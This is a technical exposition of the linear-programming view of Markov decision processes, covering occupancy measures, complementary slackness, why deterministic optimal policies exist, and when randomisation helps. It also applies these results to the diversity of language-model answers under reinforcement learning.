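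Each constraint's boundary is a straight line in the plane with axes V(1) and V(2). Van Roy plots these lines for a similar process without ties, where two lines cross at the optimum, one for the best action in each state. With the tie at c = 0.5, three lines meet at (2, 1), because both actions in state 2 attain the maximum. The tie makes the optimal face of the occupancy program larger than a point, but the dual program still has a single solution.

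*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimal values as the shadow prices of the flow constraints, meaning the rates at which the highest expected reward rises as more mass enters each state. For example, suppose we move 0.1 of the starting probability from state 2 to state 1. A start in state 1 is worth 2 and a start in state 2 is worth 1, so the highest expected reward rises by 0.5 · 0.1 · (2 − 1) = 0.05, from 0.75 to 0.80.

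Both programs require the transition probabilities, and both grow with the number of states. Van Roy gives Tetris as an example where the exact program is too large to solve. Each state consists of the falling piece and the pattern of filled squares on a 10-by-20 board. Farias and Van Roy instead approximated V by a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the column heights and the number of holes, and kept only the constraints for a sample of states.

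### Complementary slackness

If we put V* into the identity that relates the two programs, the left-hand side becomes the difference between the highest expected reward and the expected reward of π. Write g* for the slack when V = V*. Then

R* − R(π) = Σ ν(s,a) g*(s,a),

where R* is the highest expected reward. The slack g*(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally from then on. It is zero if a attains the maximum in Bellman's equation and positive if it does not. A policy's total loss is therefore the sum of these individual losses, each weighted by how often the policy incurs it.

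No term in the sum is negative, so π is optimal exactly when every term is zero. For each pair, either the mass ν(s,a) or the slack g*(s,a) must be zero. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that a policy is optimal exactly when it puts positive mass only on actions that attain the maximum in Bellman's equation. The optimal face therefore consists of all the occupancy measures that give zero mass to every pair with positive slack.

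At c = 0.5, the only positive slack in the two-state process is for switching in state 1, where it is 2 − 0 − 0.5 · 1 = 1.5. The policy (switch, stay) has mass 0.25 on that pair, so it loses 0.25 · 1.5 = 0.375 of the optimal 0.75 and earns 0.375. The policy (switch, switch) has mass 0.5 there, so it loses 0.75 and earns 0. If c falls to 0.4, V* doesn't change, but staying in state 2 now has a slack of 0.1. The policy (stay, stay) has mass 0.5 on that pair, so it loses 0.05 and earns 0.70.

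Complementary slackness allows an optimal policy to put probability on every tied action but doesn't require it to put any on a particular one. For the prompt with two correct answers and one wrong one, the slacks are 0, 0 and 1, so probability on either correct answer adds nothing to a policy's loss.

The condition also doesn't restrict what the policy does in states it never reaches. Müller and Cayci describe the optimal policies as those that use only optimal actions in every state, but they assume that every state is visited. If every run of the two-state process started in state 1 and c were 0.4, (stay, stay) would still be optimal even though staying is suboptimal in state 2, because the process would never reach state 2.

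### Manne, d'Epenoux, Derman and the textbooks

The linear program came out of research on inventory control. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) considered decisions over an infinite horizon. The unknown xᵢⱼ was the joint probability of being in state i and making decision j, which is an occupancy measure without discounting. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, appeared in April 1960 with an example from inventory control. Manne thought the method might prove efficient, but found the close link between dynamic and linear programming interesting either way.

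Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, write that the first papers reached the linear program by rephrasing the optimality equations, which leads to the program over value functions. This account doesn't fit Manne's own summary, because the unknowns there are probabilities of states and decisions.

Manne minimised the average cost per period. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, credits the discounted version to a 1960 paper by d'Epenoux, and the average-reward version to De Ghellinck and Manne, working independently. D'Epenoux's paper, in French, was also about production and storage under uncertainty. *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, which d'Epenoux published in 1963, combined dynamic and linear programming with time discounting.

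Wolfe and Dantzig (1959), in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, credited the linear programming formulation to Manne, d'Epenoux and Oliver, and extended it to problems where linear inequalities describe the available transition probabilities instead of a finite list. They also proved that some optimal solution has at most one positive unknown in each state. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note published alongside Manne's article, used the properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal solution involves no randomisation. Derman's *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) showed that, for several control problems, the optimal rules belong to a restricted class and linear programming can find them.

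Derman's textbook, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, followed in 1970 and included a chapter on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints. Derman noted in the book that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of the occupancy program for average rewards when the system can settle into separate groups of states. Kallenberg recalls that this remark prompted his research with Arie Hordijk, which solved the problem in 1979.

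One of Kallenberg's examples, with three states, shows why the average-reward case is harder. The best plan is to reach state 3 and stay there, earning 4 at every step. The optimal solution puts all its mass on staying in state 3, so ν(s) is 0 in the other two states and the formula for π gives no action there. Choosing arbitrary actions in those states could leave the system in state 1 for ever, earning 2 at every step. With discounting and a positive starting probability in every state, the term (1 − γ)μ(s) gives every state some mass, so the formula always gives an action.

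Section 6.9 of Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes contains the results for the discounted version that current courses teach. The course notes *Linear programming formulation*, updated in March 2026, list them. They include that occupancy measures correspond to solutions of the flow equations, that a formula recovers a policy from its occupancy measure, and that vertices correspond to deterministic policies.

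## Why is some optimal policy always deterministic, and which others tie with it?

Every finite Markov decision process with discounting has a deterministic optimal policy. *Fixed Points of the Set-Based Bellman Operator* (2020) credits this classical theorem to Puterman's textbook. We can prove it by counting the positive entries of an occupancy measure or by building the policy from the optimal value function. Stochastic optimal policies also exist whenever two actions tie for best in a state that an optimal policy reaches.

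### Counting positive entries

The linear program over occupancy measures has one flow equation for each state and one column of coefficients for each state-action pair. In the column for (s,a), the coefficient in the equation for state s′ is −γP(s′|s,a), plus 1 if s′ = s.

At any vertex ν of the polytope, the columns of the pairs with positive mass must be linearly independent. If they were not, some combination of them, with weights d(s,a) that are not all zero, would add up to zero. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of d would then leave every flow equation satisfied. Since d changes only positive entries of ν, a small enough multiple would keep them positive. So ν would be the midpoint of two other points of the polytope, which is impossible for a vertex.

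A matrix can't have more independent columns than rows, so a vertex has at most as many positive entries as there are states. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive entry. Each state then has exactly one, so the policy always takes the same action there.

The process with two states and the actions "stay" and "switch" has two flow equations, so a vertex has at most two positive entries. The policy (stay, switch) has the occupancy measure (0.75, 0, 0, 0.25), with two positive entries. Averaging this with the occupancy measure of (stay, stay) gives (0.625, 0, 0.25, 0.125), which is not a vertex because it has three positive entries.

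When a policy never reaches some states, there are more equations than visited states, and the count needs one more step. Suppose ν(s′) = 0. The flow equation for s′ is then

0 = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ · (the mass arriving in s′).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so both are zero. This means no run starts in s′, and no pair with positive mass leads there, so every column we kept has a zero in the row for s′. If the policy visits k states, these columns have nonzero coefficients in only k rows, so there are at most k of them. As before, each visited state therefore has exactly one positive entry. In the other states we can pick any action, which makes the policy deterministic everywhere.

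Conversely, every deterministic policy gives a vertex. Suppose its occupancy measure ν were the average of two others. Both would be zero wherever ν is zero, so each would come from a policy that takes the same actions as the original in every state it reaches. Such a policy produces the same runs as the original, so both measures would equal ν.

Several deterministic policies can share a vertex if they differ only in states they never reach, as (stay, stay) and (stay, switch) do when every run of the two-state process starts in state 1. The polytope is then a triangle, with three vertices for four deterministic policies. If a run can start in any state, vertices and deterministic policies correspond one to one, as *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) states.

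Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-values Markov decision processes*, use the counting argument for processes that end after a fixed number of steps. They handle unreachable states by changing the transition probabilities slightly so that all are positive, applying the count, and letting the changes shrink to zero. In these processes the best action may depend on the time left, so a vertex fixes an action for each state at each time. With two states, two actions in each and ten decisions, the polytope can have 4¹⁰ vertices, about a million, compared with at most four for a discounted process with the same states and actions that never ends.

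A linear objective always reaches its maximum at some vertex, and every vertex belongs to a deterministic policy. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

### Acting greedily on the optimal values

The other proof starts from the optimal value function V*, which satisfies Bellman's equation. In each state s, choose one action that attains the maximum in that equation, and call it π(s). Bellman's equation then becomes

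V*(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V*(s′).

Let V^π(s) be the expected discounted reward of a run that starts in s and follows π. This is the first reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so V^π satisfies the same equation as V*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives, for the difference D = V* − V^π,

D(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) D(s′).

The right-hand side is γ times an average of values of D, so the largest absolute value of D is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, that largest value must be 0. Therefore V^π = V*, and the greedy policy π is optimal.

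*Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) gives this argument and its converse. If a deterministic policy is optimal from every state, its values are V*. Substituting V* into the policy's Bellman equation shows that each of its actions attains the maximum.

In the two-state process with c = 0.5, both actions attain the maximum in state 2, so a greedy policy may use either there, but it must stay in state 1.

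The proof needs the discount factor γ to be below 1. Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent can either leave a state, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or wait there, which gives 0. Waiting once and then leaving still gives a total of 1, so waiting also attains the maximum in Bellman's equation. But a policy that always waits gets 0. With discounting, waiting once reduces the total from 1 to γ, so only leaving attains the maximum.

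### What each proof adds

The counting proof covers every vertex of the polytope, whether or not it is optimal for a particular reward. So it applies to any objective with a maximum at a vertex, including every continuous convex function of the occupancy measure. The Bellman proof requires an objective that adds up rewards over time.

The counting proof only gives a policy that is optimal for one starting distribution. In states that the policy doesn't reach, its actions may be poor. For example, (stay, stay) is optimal when c = 0.4 and every run starts in state 1. But a run that started in state 2 would earn a total discounted reward of 0.8 under this policy, when switching would earn 1. The greedy policy is optimal from every starting state. The Bellman proof also identifies the best action in each state, whereas the counting proof doesn't show which vertex is best.

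In *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) use extreme points to prove their main theorem for Markov decision processes. They use value functions and policy improvement for discounted rewards.

A third argument, which follows from results in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), removes the randomness one state at a time. If we change a policy in only one state, by shifting probability from one action to another, the occupancy measure moves along a straight line in one direction, so expected reward rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. We can therefore move all the probability in that state to a single action without lowering expected reward. Doing this in each state in turn converts any policy into a deterministic policy that is at least as good.

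### Which policies are optimal?

These arguments show that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but they don't rule out stochastic ones. We call an action best in a state if it attains the maximum in Bellman's equation there. By complementary slackness, a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only best actions in the states it reaches.

Optimal policies are all deterministic on the states they reach only if each of those states has a single best action. If an optimal policy reaches a state with two best actions, we can change it to choose each of them with probability 1/2. The new policy still reaches that state, because the choice made there can't affect the first arrival. It also still uses only best actions, so it is a stochastic optimal policy.

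Optimality from every starting state is a stricter requirement, because the policy must use a best action in every state. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) describes the deterministic policies that meet it as all the combinations of one best action per state. If ten states have two best actions each and every other state has one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies. Any combination works because they all have the same value function, V*, so choosing between tied actions in one state doesn't change which actions tie in another.

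Ties can depend on the discount factor. Feinberg and He restate a known result that the set of deterministic optimal policies changes at only finitely many discount factors, so a tie either lasts over a whole interval of discount factors or occurs only at isolated ones. In the two-state process with c = 0.5, staying in state 2 forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), while switching to state 1 and staying there is worth γ/(1 − γ). These are equal only at γ = 0.5. Staying is better below that value and switching is better above it.

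A language model's correct answers tie at every discount factor if each whole answer is one action. If each token is an action and the reward comes at the end, discounting reduces the value of longer correct answers more, so only the shortest ones tie for best. The four correct strings for the colouring prompt all have three digits, so with one digit per token they tie at every positive discount factor.

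### The dimension of the optimal face

Suppose every policy visits every state, and let k(s) be the number of best actions in state s. On the optimal face, only best actions can have positive mass, so the number of unknowns is the sum of k(s) over all states. There is one flow equation for each state.

These equations are independent even when we keep only the columns of best actions. If we choose one best action in each state, the resulting deterministic policy is a vertex with one positive entry per state, and the columns of a vertex's positive entries are independent. Each independent equation removes one dimension.

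The requirement that no entry be negative doesn't reduce the dimension further. A policy that mixes all the best actions in each state gives every remaining pair positive mass, so we can move a little way from it in any direction that the equations allow. The result is

dimension of the optimal face = Σ (k(s) − 1), summed over all states.

In the two-state process with c = 0.5, state 1 has one best action and state 2 has two, so the face has dimension 0 + 1 = 1 and is an edge. If every action earned the same reward, both states would have two best actions, and the face would be the whole two-dimensional polytope.

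We can check the formula by finding the dimension of the set of optimal policies. In each state, the ways to divide probability among the k(s) best actions form a simplex of dimension k(s) − 1. An optimal policy takes one point from each simplex, so the dimensions add. Müller and Cayci note that when every policy visits every state, the map from policies to occupancy measures is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, so the set of optimal occupancy measures has the same dimension.

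*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization* adds that this map also preserves the pattern of vertices, edges and higher faces, though not lengths or angles. The policies of the two-state process form a square whose axes are the probabilities of switching in each state. Their occupancy measures form a quadrilateral with unequal sides.

If optimal policies reach different states, we should sum over the states that at least one of them reaches. The dimension formula still works, but the face may have fewer vertices than there are combinations of tied choices. In the colouring prompt with one digit per action, two choices tie at the first digit, at the second digit after a 1, and at the second digit after a 3, so the dimension is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The face has four vertices, one for each correct string, rather than eight, because a policy that starts with 1 never uses its choice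 for what follows a 3. It therefore has the pattern of a tetrahedron, as it does when a whole string is one action.

For one prompt with m correct answers, the optimal face has dimension m − 1. Entropy varies continuously from 0 at a corner of this face to log m at its centre, so an expected reward of 1 is compatible with any entropy in that range. The maximum is 1.39 with four correct answers and 5.87 with 355, the largest number of solutions in the benchmark of d'Aliberti and colleagues.

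With several prompts, the dimensions of their optimal faces add. If 1,000 prompts have four correct answers each, and the policy can set the probabilities for each prompt separately, the optimal face has 3,000 dimensions. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one prompt can also change the probabilities for another.

### Randomising at every step or once at the start

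We can choose at random between the tied actions each time a run reaches a tied state, or choose a deterministic policy at random before the run and follow it throughout. The two methods can have the same occupancy measure but produce different runs.

If a fair coin chooses between (stay, stay) and (stay, switch) at the start of each run of the two-state process, half the runs that start in state 2 stay there for ever, and the other half leave immediately. The policy with the same occupancy measure stays in state 2 with probability 2/3 at every step. Under this policy, every run leaves state 2 with probability 1, after three actions on average.

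| Time | Still in state 2, coin tossed once at the start | Still in state 2, fresh choice at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Discounted share of time | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The columns differ at every time after the start, but their discounted averages agree. An occupancy measure adds up the time spent on each pair and doesn't record how the visits are distributed among runs.

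*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization* gives the general conversion between stepwise probabilities and weights at the start, for two policies that differ in a single state s. If a policy uses the action of policy A there with probability p, and the action of policy B otherwise, the equivalent weight on A at the start is

w = p · ν_p(s) / ν_A(s),

where ν_p(s) and ν_A(s) are the masses at s under the stepwise policy and under A. In the example, A is (stay, stay) and the formula simplifies to w = p/(2 − p). A probability of 2/3 at each step is equivalent to a weight of 1/2 at the start, and a probability of 0.9 to a weight of 0.82.

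Any optimal policy has the same occupancy measure as a random choice among deterministic optimal policies, because every point of the optimal face is a weighted average of its vertices. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point of a p-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most p + 1 of its vertices. If there are ten states with two best actions each, 1,024 deterministic policies are optimal from every start. The optimal face has at most ten dimensions, so mixing at most 11 of these policies is enough to match the occupancy measure of any optimal policy.

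Within a single answer from a language model, the two kinds of randomising are indistinguishable if they have the same occupancy measure. The state is all the text so far, so only one path leads to each complete answer, and the occupancy mass on the last token of that path determines the answer's probability.

Repeated sampling distinguishes a random choice among deterministic models from a single model that randomises its answers. Suppose four models each always give a different correct string for the colouring prompt. If we choose one of them at random and ask it ten times, we get the same string ten times. A single model that gives each string with probability 1/4 does this with probability 1/262,144. Both arrangements have an expected reward of 1, and both give each string a quarter of the time on average. Averaging answers over several training runs can therefore hide collapse within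 the face if each run ends at a different vertex.

### Infinite state and action spaces

With infinitely many states or actions, the set of occupancy measures is no longer a polytope and counting equations doesn't help, so extreme points take the place of vertices.

*Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) studies processes that end when they reach a special state and incur no further cost. The occupancy measure is the expected number of times the process uses each state-action pair before it ends. Discounting is a special case, in which the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each action. The state and action spaces must be Borel spaces, a broad class that includes countable sets and ordinary n-dimensional space.

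They prove that a finite occupancy measure is extreme among the finite ones exactly when some deterministic policy generates it, and that this policy need not depend on time or history. The theorem doesn't require the transitions or costs to be continuous. It still holds when other policies have infinite occupancy measures, which happens when their expected time to the end is infinite, but it doesn't describe those measures.

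This doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. For example, suppose there is one state, the actions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n earns 1 − 1/n. Every deterministic policy gives an extreme point, but none is optimal, because a higher-numbered action always earns more. Piunovskiy and Zhang cite sufficient conditions for a deterministic optimal policy when the aim is to minimise an expected total cost:

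- The action space is compact.
- The expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously with the current state and action.
- The costs are nonnegative and lower semicontinuous, so a cost may jump downwards at a point but not upwards.

Even when deterministic optimal policies exist, some stochastic optimal policies may not be finite mixtures of them. Piunovskiy and Zhang adapt an example with three states before the end, no discounting and a limit of 3 on the expected number of steps in two of the states. All policies within this limit are equally good. In one state, the system can either wait or move on. A deterministic policy that reaches the end takes 2.5 steps on average, and one that waits for ever takes infinitely many. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step in that state to decide whether to wait takes exactly 3 on average. No weighted average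 of 2.5 and infinity equals 3, so this policy is optimal but isn't a mixture of deterministic ones. This can't happen in a finite discounted process, because the occupancy measures form a bounded polytope.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, describe the faces when the expected time until the process ends is finite under every policy. The smallest face containing an occupancy measure ν consists of every occupancy measure that is at most c times ν everywhere for some constant c. In a finite process, these are the occupancy measures that put weight only on state-action pairs where ν does.

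With infinitely many actions, two policies can use the same state-action pairs and still have different smallest faces containing them. Suppose a single state has infinitely many tied actions and the process ends after one of them. One policy gives action n probability 1/2ⁿ, and another gives it probability proportional to 1/n². Both use every action and both are optimal. But the ratio of the second probability to the first grows without limit, so the second policy is outside the smallest face that contains the first.

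Their results on mixtures assume that the process is uniformly absorbing, meaning that the expected time remaining after step n shrinks to zero as n grows, at a single rate for all policies. Discounted processes meet this condition. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that if the smallest face containing an occupancy measure has dimension at most p, then a mixture of p + 1 deterministic policies generates that measure. This result extends the p + 1 count from Carathéodory's theorem to infinite spaces.

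The converse they state, that a mixture of p + 1 deterministic policies always lies on a face of dimension at most p, is false in the two-state process. The equal mixture of (stay, stay) and (switch, switch) has a mass of 0.25 on all four pairs. Since all four entries are positive, the smallest face that contains it is the whole two-dimensional polytope, whereas the converse would put a mixture of two policies on an edge. Similarly, the centre of a square is the midpoint of a diagonal but doesn't lie on any edge. Their formula for the smallest number of policies in a mixture uses this converse, so it gives only an upper bound.

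The same paper has a separate theorem, independent of the converse, for uniformly absorbing processes with d bounded reward functions. For any policy, some mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies has the same d expected rewards. With a single reward function, two deterministic policies are enough, and the better of the two has at least as high an expected reward as the original policy. So if an optimal policy exists, a deterministic one does too, even without continuity or a finite state space.

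## When must an optimal policy randomise?

The proof that some optimal policy is deterministic assumes that expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure and that the flow equations and non-negativity are the only constraints. It also assumes that the agent sees the state and can choose its action probabilities separately in each state, and that the reward function and transition probabilities don't depend on its policy. If any of these assumptions fails, a stochastic policy may be better than every deterministic one.

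### Nonlinear objectives

Suppose half of a language model's users want answer A and half want answer B, and the model can't tell which kind of user is asking. Each user gets two independent samples and is happy if at least one is the answer they want. If the model answers A with probability p, it disappoints a user who wants A with probability (1 − p)² and a user who wants B with probability p². The share of happy users is

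1 − ½(1 − p)² − ½p² = ½ + p(1 − p).

Always answering A satisfies 50% of users, while answering A or B with equal probability satisfies 75%. The share of satisfied users is strictly concave in p, the probability of answering A, so the even split is the only optimum. If each user received only one sample, the share would be 50% for every p, and all policies would tie.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, study an uneven version. One of two actions pays 1 and the other pays 0. The first action is the one that pays with probability 0.75, and whichever it is pays on every try. The policy gets M tries and keeps the best result. If p is the probability of the likelier action, the expected result is

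0.75 · [1 − (1 − p)^M] + 0.25 · [1 − p^M].

For M of 2 or more, setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = 3^(1/(M − 1)).

| Tries (M) | Best p | Expected result at the best p | Expected result at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Randomising helps here because the rewarded action is the same on every try. If it were redrawn independently for each try, the best policy would always choose the likelier action, and at least one of two tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.25² ≈ 0.94.

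Mixing also stops helping once the agent knows which action is rewarded. The objective is then 1 − (1 − p)^M, and Nishimori and colleagues note that it is largest at p = 1 for every M. Replacing p with Z, the total probability of a correct answer, and M with k gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always answers 113 to the colouring prompt therefore has a perfect pass@k, and so does one that splits its answers among the four correct strings.

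In the example with two kinds of users, the model must randomise only because both samples come from the same policy. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, instead train k policies and take one sample from each. If one policy always answers A and the other always answers B, every user is happy without any randomness. More generally, with a single prompt, the expected result is linear in each policy while the others stay fixed, so we can move the policies to vertices one at a time without lowering the expected result. Sampling independently from a single policy is an inefficient way to cover several answers. Mahajan and colleagues calculate that five samples from an even mixture of five answers include all five only 3.84% of the time.

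A model can also put several answers into one output. The whole list is then a single action, so always listing both A and B is a deterministic optimal policy. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient. Its coverage score was 0.79, against 0.62 for three independent samples from a model trained to give one diagnosis, and it used a little over half as many tokens. However, its first answer was less accurate (0.42 against 0.50). *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that if people use only the best few items on a list of recommendations, the optimal list is varied even when the objective gives no credit for variety, and this list need not be random.

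Some objectives depend directly on the policy's probabilities. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts from the usual 1 or 0 the probability that the model gave to its answer. With the two kinds of users and one sample, answer A earns ½ − p on average and B earns ½ − (1 − p), so an answer with more than half the probability earns less on average than the other. Policy gradient training treats the subtracted number as fixed at each step, so it pushes p towards ½. If the users are split differently, it pushes the policy towards their proportions, because it follows the gradient that lowers the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the policy's probabilities and the target ones.

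The aim in a decision process may be to cover all state-action pairs evenly. In the two-state process, choosing each action half the time puts a mass of 0.25 on every pair, which gives the occupancy measure an entropy of log 4 (1.39). A deterministic policy uses only two pairs, so the entropy of its occupancy measure is at most log 2 (0.69). No fixed reward could make the even policy the only optimum, because a linear objective with a maximum at an interior point is constant. An entropy bonus can move the optimum into the interior, as a KL penalty does.

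### Budgets and other constraints

In a constrained Markov decision process, one reward function sets the objective and the others restrict what the policy may do (*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, 2020). In the two-state process with c = 0.4, the best policy is (stay, switch), with an expected reward of 0.75. Now suppose that switching uses energy, and a budget limits the total mass on switching to 0.1.

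The budget cuts the quadrilateral of occupancy measures down to a triangle. In the coordinates (ν(1,switch), ν(2,switch)), its corners are (0, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0). Only (0, 0) corresponds to a deterministic policy, (stay, stay), which earns 0.70. The best corner is (0, 0.1), which earns 0.72. Its policy always stays in state 1 and switches in state 2 with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

The budget applies to the average over runs. Choosing (stay, switch) with probability 0.4 at the start, and (stay, stay) otherwise, gives the same occupancy measure and meets the budget exactly. But the runs that follow (stay, switch) have an average switching mass of 0.25, two and a half times the limit.

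Each constraint adds one equation, so with J constraints a vertex has at most J more positive entries than visited states. Some optimal policy therefore needs at most J actions beyond one per visited state, in total across all states. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies a bound of this kind, due to Altman, to trials that change how they allocate treatments as results come in. If we instead randomise once at the start, we need at most J + 1 deterministic policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang extend this result to infinite spaces. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites Feinberg and Rothblum's theorem that we can order these policies so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. In the energy example, (stay, stay) and (stay, switch) differ only in state 2.

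Optimising a risk measure can have a similar effect to adding a single constraint. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) maximises the average reward in one tail of the distribution. The linear program has two more constraints than there are states, and one of the solution's positive entries is an auxiliary variable, so some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

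Continuous states can make randomisation unnecessary even under constraints. In *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) prove that the extreme points are still deterministic policies when constraints fix the values of several expected rewards. Their result covers uniformly absorbing processes in which no single state ever has positive probability. In such processes, the state can supply the variation that randomisation would otherwise provide. For example, instead of switching at random, a controller that reads an exact temperature could switch only when the later decimal places fall in a certain range.

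### States that look alike

A corridor has three cells, with a goal in the middle one. Each run starts in the left or right cell with equal probability. The agent has no memory and cannot tell these two cells apart. In the left cell, moving right reaches the goal and moving left hits a wall. In the right cell, the reverse is true. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.5.

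An agent that always moves right reaches the goal at once in half the runs and never in the rest, so its expected discounted reward is 0.5. If it moves left or right with equal probability at each step, its value V satisfies V = ½ + ½ · ½ · V, which gives V = 2/3, the highest value a memoryless agent can achieve.

Choosing a direction once, before the run, earns only 0.5. So the agent that randomises at every step does better than any mixture of deterministic memoryless policies, which can't happen when the agent sees the state. Here the agent must move right with the same probability in both cells, so

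ν(left cell, right) / ν(left cell) = ν(right cell, right) / ν(right cell).

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in the occupancy measure. Expected reward is still linear, but the set of possible occupancy measures is curved. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* uses finitely many polynomial constraints to describe these sets in general. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

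An agent with memory could try right, then left. It would always arrive by the second move and earn ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75 on average. A memoryless agent may repeat a failed move, just as two independent samples from a language model may both be A.

*Chapter13 short corridor* (2018) plots a textbook example in which three cells in a row look the same to the agent, the middle cell reverses left and right, and the goal lies beyond the right-hand end. A deterministic policy must choose the same direction in every cell, so it never reaches the goal from the left-hand cell. If the policy instead chooses "right" with probability p, the expected number of steps from that cell is (4 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)). The agent needs the fewest steps at p = 0.59, where it takes 11.7 on average, compared with 44 at p = 0.95 and 82 at p = 0.05.

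*Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh, 2017) bounds how much randomness a memoryless policy needs. If an observation is consistent with at most k states, some optimal memoryless policy chooses among at most k actions after that observation.

To prove this, we start from any policy and look for new action probabilities that are at least as good in each of the k states, assuming that the agent follows the old policy afterwards. The value in each state is linear in the new probabilities, so when k = 1, some vertex of the simplex is good enough. Each further state adds a linear inequality that cuts the polytope, and every face of the cut polytope lies in a face of the polytope before the cut that has at most one more dimension. Some point on a face of the simplex of dimension at most k − 1 therefore satisfies all k inequalities, and it uses at most k actions. Making this change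 for every observation gives a policy that is at least as good as the old one in every state.

When every observation identifies the state, k is 1 and the bound reduces to the deterministic theorem. In the three-cell corridor, k is 2 and the optimal policy uses two actions. Montúfar and Rauh also note that the k actions may differ from those an agent would choose if it knew the state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* constructs processes where the optimal memoryless policy uses every available action after every observation. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the others send it back to the start.

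### Restricted policy classes

Suppose an agent can only draw one of two given policies at each step, with fixed probabilities. At the first step, policy 1 goes through door 1 and policy 2 goes through door 2. Behind either door, the agent receives a penalty of 1 if it draws the same policy again and no penalty if it draws the other. If it draws policy 1 with probability w, the expected penalty is w² + (1 − w)², ignoring discounting. This is 1 for either policy alone and ½ for an even mix. An unrestricted agent would avoid the penalty by going through door 1 and then following policy 2.

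This is a small case of the construction that *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2019) uses to prove that finding the best blend is NP-hard. As w goes from 0 to 1, the occupancy measures trace a curve that is not a convex set, so the vertex argument doesn't apply.

A neural network is also a restricted class, because all prompts share its parameters. In an extreme case, the network can't distinguish two prompts, one with the correct answer A and the other with B. This is the same problem as the model with two kinds of users, so an even split between A and B maximises pass@2. Less extreme sharing can also create conflicts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that pass@k and pass@1 weight prompts differently, so an update to the shared parameters that raises one can lower the other.

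Mahajan and colleagues compared several policies with a single policy on Sudoku puzzles, using adapters (small trainable additions to a fixed model). Five adapters with one sample each solved 80.3% of the puzzles, while five samples from a single adapter solved 74.2%. Making the single adapter five times larger did not change its score. An unrestricted policy could solve every puzzle with its first sample, so the difference must come from the limits of the trained policies or of their training.

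### Opponents who respond

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best policy is to always play paper, which scores ½ − ¼ = 0.25 on average. But an opponent who learns of this policy will switch to scissors and win every time.

Let r, p and s be our probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. We earn p − s on average if the opponent plays rock, s − r if they play paper, and r − p if they play scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so the lowest is negative unless all three are zero. An opponent who knows our policy can therefore beat it on average unless r = p = s = 1/3.

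The amount we can guarantee is the lowest of three linear functions of the policy, so it is concave. Conversely, we can treat any smooth concave objective as a game, because at each point it equals the lowest of its tangent planes. Maximising it is like facing an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses one of those planes as the reward.

### Language models trained on a fixed reward

A language model trained on a fixed reward clearly breaks only one of the assumptions, that the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt. The model observes the state, which is the text so far, and a checker with a fixed rule doesn't respond to the policy. Even if users want different things, the expected reward for one sample is still linear in the policy's probabilities, because each answer earns its average reward over the users.

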